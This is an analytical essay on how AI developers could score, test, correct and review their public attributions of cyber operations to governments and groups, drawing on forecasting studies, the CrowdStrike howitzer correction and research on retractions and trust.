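Suppose a developer makes 20 attributions with 90% confidence and 15 turn out to be true. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, is (15 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9²) / 20, or 0.21. If it had given every attribution 75% confidence, it would have scored 0.1875. The developer may have been unlucky, but if each attribution had a 90% chance of being true, 15 or fewer would turn out true only about 4% of the time.

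That 4% assumes the claims are independent. If all five false claims relied on the same faulty list of servers, the developer made one mistake five times, and bad luck is a more plausible explanation than it seems. Twenty claims are also too few to show how overconfident the analysts are. A team that is right 80% of the time would still get 15 or fewer right in about 37% of sets of 20.

The score also depends on which cases a developer publishes. If 90% of its published claims are true, it can assign 90% to every claim and score 0.09, even if its analysts can't tell their strong cases from their weak ones. A competitor with better analysts might score worse because it takes on harder cases. Alongside their average score, developers should therefore report how many claims in each probability range, such as 80–95%, proved true, proved false or remain unresolved.

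Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, showed that this kind of scoring is practical. They took 1,514 forecasts from reports that an intelligence unit wrote between 2005 and 2011. Each forecast gave a probability out of ten. For example, analysts called it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Experts then tracked what happened. The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074, where lower is better. Using the overall frequency of the events as the probability for every forecast would have scored 0.240. In 94% of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't.

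The main fault in the forecasts Mandel and Barnes studied was excessive caution, especially on difficult and important questions. They corrected much of this afterwards by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%. The typical gap between the forecasts and perfect calibration fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. A developer with a long enough record could adjust its own probabilities in the same way, although it should never go to 100% when a hacker may have planted the evidence.

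About 20% of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, usually because the analysts had not defined the event precisely enough. The share would probably be higher for threat reports, because they rely on terms such as "linked to". Roughly 16% of all the forecasts used words such as "could" or "might", which are too vague to convert into a number.

More definite words can be scored. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up study, translated words such as "likely" into numbers for 2,013 forecasts and again found very good calibration, with some underconfidence. A developer could score its old threat reports the same way, as long as it decides what it meant by "likely" before looking at the outcomes.

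### Waiting for the truth

A developer may never learn whether an attribution was correct, whereas a six-month forecast can be checked after six months. Confirmation usually comes from an indictment, a leak, a confession or a government statement, and it can take years. American prosecutors charged Russian officers over Olympic Destroyer more than two and a half years after the attack. Even then, an indictment is only an accusation, leaks mostly expose organisations with poor security, and people who confess may be boasting.

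The cases that get resolved are not a random sample. Suppose a developer makes 100 claims about government sponsors with 80% confidence in each, but only 70 are true. Outside evidence eventually confirms 30% of the true claims (21) and disproves 10% of the false ones (3). Of the 24 resolved claims, about 88% are true. The developer would conclude from these that it had been a little too cautious, even though it was overconfident across all 100.

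This bias is plausible for claims about governments, because prosecutors look for people to charge and seldom announce that a rival state was innocent. It could go the other way for companies, since a wrongly accused company has a strong reason to publish proof of its innocence. A developer should therefore keep separate scores for different types of claim, and exclude from those scores any confirmation that rests on its own logs.

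To prevent arguments later, analysts can write down what evidence would settle each claim when they publish it. For "Country X's government ordered or paid for the work", they might accept a payment record or a conviction as proof. They might treat evidence of another customer as lowering the probability of the claim without disproving it, since the hackers may have had two customers.

### Testing analysts in the meantime

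Without waiting for an indictment, a developer can learn something about its accuracy by giving a second team the same logs but not the original team's conclusion. The developer should also withhold the cluster's label in case it hints at a country, as Anthropic's labels seem to. If the teams name different sponsors in 20 of 100 cases, at least one team is wrong in each of the 20, so their average error rate is at least 10%. If they agree, they could still both be wrong, particularly if both have read the same public report about the group they name.

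Another option is to test analysts on cases where the developer knows the answer. Staff could run a mock operation in which they pose as a contractor on some accounts, imitate a known group on others and connect through a reseller on the rest, without telling the analysts which accounts are fake. This is a good test of whether analysts can group accounts and notice a false flag, but a weaker test of whether they can identify sponsors, because staff can only imitate what they imagine a ministry would do, and the analysts may imagine the same things.

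Identity checks could provide real cases with known answers. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs that they are reselling Claude or are in a country it doesn't serve. Before the result arrives, an analyst could estimate the user's country from the language and working hours in the logs, then compare the estimate with the result. People who agree to a check are probably easier to locate than spies, so analysts would do better on this test than in their hardest cases. The developer should give the analysts only the country, not the passport.

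Developers could also swap cases. OpenAI could send Anthropic a redacted file and ask for a judgement without revealing its own, and vice versa. Analysts at another company are less likely to share the original team's assumptions. The method would not suit accusations of illicit distillation, since American developers have a common interest in those. It would also miss some deception, because an operator can tell the same lie to both companies' chatbots.

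### The Ukrainian howitzers

The security company CrowdStrike had to correct a well-known report because it had misread someone else's figures. *Danger Close*, published on 22 December 2016, announced that CrowdStrike had found malware called X-Agent in an Android app for Ukrainian artillery crews. Yaroslav Sherstyuk, an officer, had written the original app, which had about 9,000 users and cut the time needed to aim a D-30 howitzer from minutes to under 15 seconds. CrowdStrike attributed the infected version to Fancy Bear, a group it considered likely to be part of Russian military intelligence (the GRU), and suggested that the malware could have revealed roughly where the guns were.

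To show how deadly this might have been, CrowdStrike wrote that Ukraine had lost over 80% of its D-30s in two years of war. The company took the figure from a blogger in Crimea, who had cited the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research organisation that publishes an annual count of the world's armed forces.

Nobody at the institute seems to have known about this until the American broadcaster Voice of America (VOA) called in February 2017. According to VOA's *Think Tank*, the IISS had sharply lowered its estimate of Ukraine's artillery because it had reassessed the numbers and reassigned some units to the airborne forces. Most of the reduction came before the war. CrowdStrike had counted howitzers listed on a different line of a table as destroyed by the Russians.

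VOA published the institute's objection on 21 March, and CrowdStrike revised its report two days later. VOA's *Cyber Firm Rewrites Part of Disputed Russian Hacking Report* (2017) describes the changes.

| | December 2016 | March 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of D-30s lost | Over 80% | 15–20%, in combat |
| Comparison with other artillery | The highest losses of any type | Deleted |
| Effect of the malware | "May have contributed" to the high losses | Deleted |
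| Source of the figures | A blogger citing the IISS | The IISS |
| Who infected the app | Fancy Bear | Fancy Bear |

The original figure was therefore at least four times too high. The revised figure leaves out the guns of a naval infantry battalion in Crimea that was "effectively captured wholesale", but finding those guns would hardly have required an infected app. Ukraine's defence ministry had already said in January that the losses were "several times smaller" than CrowdStrike's number, which fits the revised figure well. VOA paraphrased this as a claim that the losses "never happened", so it also made its source sound more definite than it was.

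The comparison with other artillery mattered more than the 80% figure. If D-30s had suffered much heavier losses than guns whose crews didn't use the app, that would have been some evidence that the malware helped the Russians. Heavy D-30 losses by themselves would not suggest this, because the whole army was under fire. Once CrowdStrike deleted the comparison, it had no published evidence that the malware had led to the loss of any Ukrainian howitzers.

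The error also affected CrowdStrike's more famous attribution, which blamed Fancy Bear for hacking the Democratic National Committee (DNC) before the 2016 American election. Emptywheel's *On CrowdStrike's Curiously Timed Report Claiming Newfound "High" Confidence* recounts that the company had only medium confidence that this group belonged to the GRU until it found the infected app. Its co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch then said, "we have high confidence". He reasoned that only the Russian military would want to track Ukrainian gunners, and that whoever did so had used the same malware against the DNC.

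Jeffrey Carr, who had also criticised Mandiant's APT1 report, objected that people outside Russia had obtained X-Agent's source code too, so different groups could have attacked the app and the DNC. CrowdStrike maintained that only Fancy Bear used it. A writer at the blog emptywheel thought Russia had quite likely infected the app, but that CrowdStrike's report did not justify high confidence that Russia had hacked the DNC. American intelligence agencies also concluded that Russia hacked the DNC, so CrowdStrike's conclusion may well have been right.

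When CrowdStrike made its correction, a spokeswoman said the changes did not affect the "core premise" that Fancy Bear had put malware in the app. That is fair, since the number of howitzers Ukraine lost has no bearing on whether the malware was there. But she doesn't appear to have addressed whether CrowdStrike still had high confidence about the GRU. If the losses had played no part in that judgement, CrowdStrike could have kept its high confidence and explained why in one sentence.

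CrowdStrike did well to act within two days of VOA's article, date the change, and name the researcher who had supplied the new figure. But the note on its web page mentions only the number of howitzers, not the deleted claim about the malware's effect. In June 2026, more than nine years later, the "over 80%" figure was still in the list of key points below the note. The company could have avoided the problem by contacting the IISS before publication, but it had contacted neither the IISS nor Sherstyuk.

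### When clusters merge, split or change names

Security companies routinely revise which activity they group together. They rarely describe this as correcting an error, and often it isn't. Mandiant (2022) had tracked a series of intrusions as two clusters, UNC2652 and UNC2542, and merged both into APT29 in April 2022. It considers APT29 likely to be sponsored by Russia's SVR. Keeping the clusters separate until the evidence was good enough was a sensible precaution. Mandiant did the same with UNC2452, the cluster behind the SolarWinds hack, which it merged into APT29 after what Security Solutions Media calls an extensive comparison of the two.

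A merger can still introduce an error. When an unnamed cluster becomes part of APT29, readers will assume that the SVR was probably behind everything the cluster did. Analysts may also treat the cluster's servers as evidence of the SVR's involvement in later cases. If the merger was a mistake, the company has to find and reconsider every later judgement that relied on it. The company can only do this if it recorded which original cluster each piece of evidence came from.

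Anthropic may have been too quick to group separate actors together when it reported on ShinyHunters. It described several groups of suspected affiliates that had their own tools and ways of working, but concluded from their approaches and objectives that they were "part of the same overall operation". Criminals who steal credentials and demand ransoms have similar objectives whether or not they work together. Anthropic may have better evidence, such as shared payments, but similar methods alone would support only a much weaker claim.

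A company may also have to split a cluster, for example because the server that connected two sets of accounts belonged to a reseller. It should then tell readers which of its earlier claims apply to which part. If it had attributed the original cluster to a government, it should not automatically attribute either part to that government.

Google's *Suspected Attribution* describes a way to link a cluster to a named group before the link is certain. Google marks the link as "Confirmed" if it has full confidence, "Suspected" if it has high or moderate confidence, and "Possible Association" if it has low confidence. An AI developer could use similar grades, preferably with probabilities. It could then strengthen or weaken a link between two clusters without declaring them to be the same.

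Changing a group's name need not change any claim about the group. In 2026 Google began to rename several dozen of the most active groups it tracks, but kept the old names searchable and preserved the names that other companies use. Anthropic's labels had four digits in November 2025 and five in September 2026, so a public list matching its old labels to its new ones would be useful too. If a label contains a country code and the country turns out to be wrong, the developer should announce a correction and not just a new name.

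### What a correction should contain

No AI developer appears to have publicly withdrawn an attribution, but it is unlikely that every attribution was right. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks. If it had made one independent claim about each of 40 networks, and each claim had a 90% chance of being right, about four would be wrong on average, and the chance that all were right would be only 1.5%. Some of its claims were probably more than 90% likely to be right, but developers may also have made mistakes that nobody has found, or found mistakes that they haven't announced.

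Developers already know how to publish corrections. The day after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it added a dated change log at the start. In one entry, Anthropic explains that it removed a quote it had attributed to Mythos Preview because another Claude model had written it. Anthropic also dated and explained its correction of the attack speed in GTG-1002. Threat reports could have the same kind of log at the top of the page, where readers will see it.

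Each entry should explain why the developer made the change. In 2024 a Chinese government agency, CVERC, noticed that the security company ThreatMon had removed some indicators of compromise from a report about a ransomware gang. CVERC claimed that American intelligence had forced the company to hide evidence, and used this to argue that a Chinese state hacking group called Volt Typhoon did not exist. ThreatMon told The Record (*Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*) that it had removed the indicators because further analysis suggested they might be wrong. An explanation in the report might not have stopped CVERC, but other readers could have checked it.

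A company may change its wording for reasons unrelated to the evidence. A Reuters story in Claims Journal (2026) cites two people who said that executives at Palo Alto Networks had softened a Unit 42 report about a spying campaign. A draft linked the hackers to Beijing, but the published version described a "state-aligned group that operates out of Asia". The two said the executives feared retaliation against staff and customers after China banned the company's software. Palo Alto called any connection with the ban "speculative and false".

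If the sources are right, the analysts were confident in a claim that readers never saw, and Unit 42's rules for naming groups made no difference. Protecting staff can be a good reason not to name a government, but the company could have said openly that it was withholding the attribution instead of publishing a vaguer one. A developer should keep an internal log of every change to an attribution between the first draft and publication, recording who made it and any new evidence. An outside reviewer could then tell whether the analysts had changed their minds or someone had overruled them.

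The log should also cover changes in probability. Suppose a new piece of evidence led a developer to raise a claim from 60% to 90%. If that evidence turns out to be worthless, the estimate should go back to 60%, even though nobody has shown that the claim is false. For the invented attack on three telecoms companies, an entry might read:

> **1 June 2027:** We now see a roughly even chance (45–55%) that Country X's government ordered or paid for the work. We previously called this likely (55–80%). Our main evidence was a user's statement that a ministry was the customer. We have since learned that the user told another company a different story. Our other judgements have not changed.

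The entry withdraws the old probability and gives the new one, because readers find it hard to work out what to believe from a retraction alone. In *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025) found that people changed their beliefs less after a retraction than after equivalent new information, and did not fully return to what they would have believed without the retracted evidence. People also took longer to respond to retractions and made more mistakes, which suggests that disregarding a piece of evidence is difficult.

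Many people who relied on the original claim will never look at the log, so the developer should tell them about the correction directly. It knows which authorities, companies and victims received its findings, and it can find the main public references, such as the MITRE ATT&CK entry on GTG-1002. If Anthropic no longer attributed GTG-1002 to China, MITRE would have to rewrite its description of the hackers but could keep the more than 20 hacking techniques listed below it. The developer should tell governments first, because they may have refused someone a visa or imposed sanctions based on the original claim.

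### Right of reply and regular reviews

Before naming a company or person, a developer should normally send them a summary of the claim and the main evidence, and give them a week to reply. It should publish the reply, or a fair summary of it, next to the claim. At any time after publication, the named party should be able to ask for a review by someone who did not work on the case. Banned users can already appeal in a similar way.

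Guilty parties will abuse this right, perhaps by using the week to prepare a publicity campaign or by asking for more evidence to find out how the developer caught them. A fixed deadline and a summary without technical details would limit the damage. The developer should also skip the advance notice if it could endanger a victim or help a suspect escape the police. A simple denial should not change the developer's estimate much, but an accused company might produce evidence the developer can check, such as proof that someone stole its API key.

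Developers should review all their attributions on a schedule, perhaps after six months and then every year, because complaints will not reveal the sponsors that escaped blame. They should look for these missed sponsors as well as for parties they wrongly blamed. They should also reopen a case when prosecutors file charges, relevant information leaks or another company publishes findings about the same group. If checking every case is too much work, they can check all those that name a person, company or government and a random sample of the rest.

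A schedule also makes it easier for analysts to admit doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves. The Association for Psychological Science describes a survey in which 44% of 316 researchers had lost trust in at least one of their own findings. Only 17% of those researchers said their doubts were on the public record. People with doubts may have been more likely to answer the survey, so the 44% could be too high. But threat analysts probably have similar doubts, and their employer may be less keen than a university to make those doubts public.

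### Do corrections damage trust?

A developer may worry that visible corrections will make people trust it less, and some evidence supports this. Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*, showed 2,862 Americans a simulated Twitter feed containing a false story from the Canadian broadcaster CBC about a Canadian who had become an executioner for the Islamic State. Participants then saw the CBC retract the story, someone else question it, both, or neither.

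| What people saw after the story | Change in accuracy of belief | Change in trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction by the CBC | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Questions from someone else | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction, then questions | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Questions, then retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

Both changes are measured on four-point scales, relative to people who saw neither message. Only 19% of the people who saw the retraction alone still thought the story was accurate, compared with 63% of those who saw no correction. The loss of trust was much smaller than the drop in belief, but it occurred even when the CBC spoke before its critic.

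Comparing the second and last rows is useful for a developer that critics have already questioned. Admitting the error after someone else had raised questions lost the CBC another 0.08 points of trust but made people's beliefs 0.41 points more accurate. That tradeoff seems good for the public, though a company that cares only about its reputation might reject it.

Research on scientists suggests the opposite. Fickman, in *Common*, describes experiments by Adam Fetterman's team at the University of Houston. In one, about 500 people read an invented article about a scientist whose finding another researcher had failed to reproduce. They rated the scientist as more trustworthy when he or she admitted being wrong than when he or she defended the finding or declined to comment.

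The difference probably depends on what people already knew. Fetterman's readers all knew that the finding had failed a test, so admitting this could show honesty without revealing much bad news. In the Twitter experiment, the critic only asked why the CBC had trusted an unreliable source, and the retraction confirmed that the story was unsound. A developer should therefore expect to gain trust by admitting an error that someone else has already demonstrated, and to lose a little trust by admitting one that nobody else had noticed.

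Nobody outside the developer would notice most attribution errors, because only the developer can read its logs. Admitting an error could damage its reputation, so it has a reason to stay silent while a wrongly named company continues to lose customers. Some of the researchers behind the Twitter study argued in Nieman Lab that news organisations should correct their mistakes even if they lose credibility in the short term. The case is stronger for AI developers, because a newspaper's rivals can often interview the same sources, but nobody else can reread a banned user's prompts. A developer can make it harder to stay silent by committing in advance to publish the results of its reviews, including how many attributions it checked and how many it changed.
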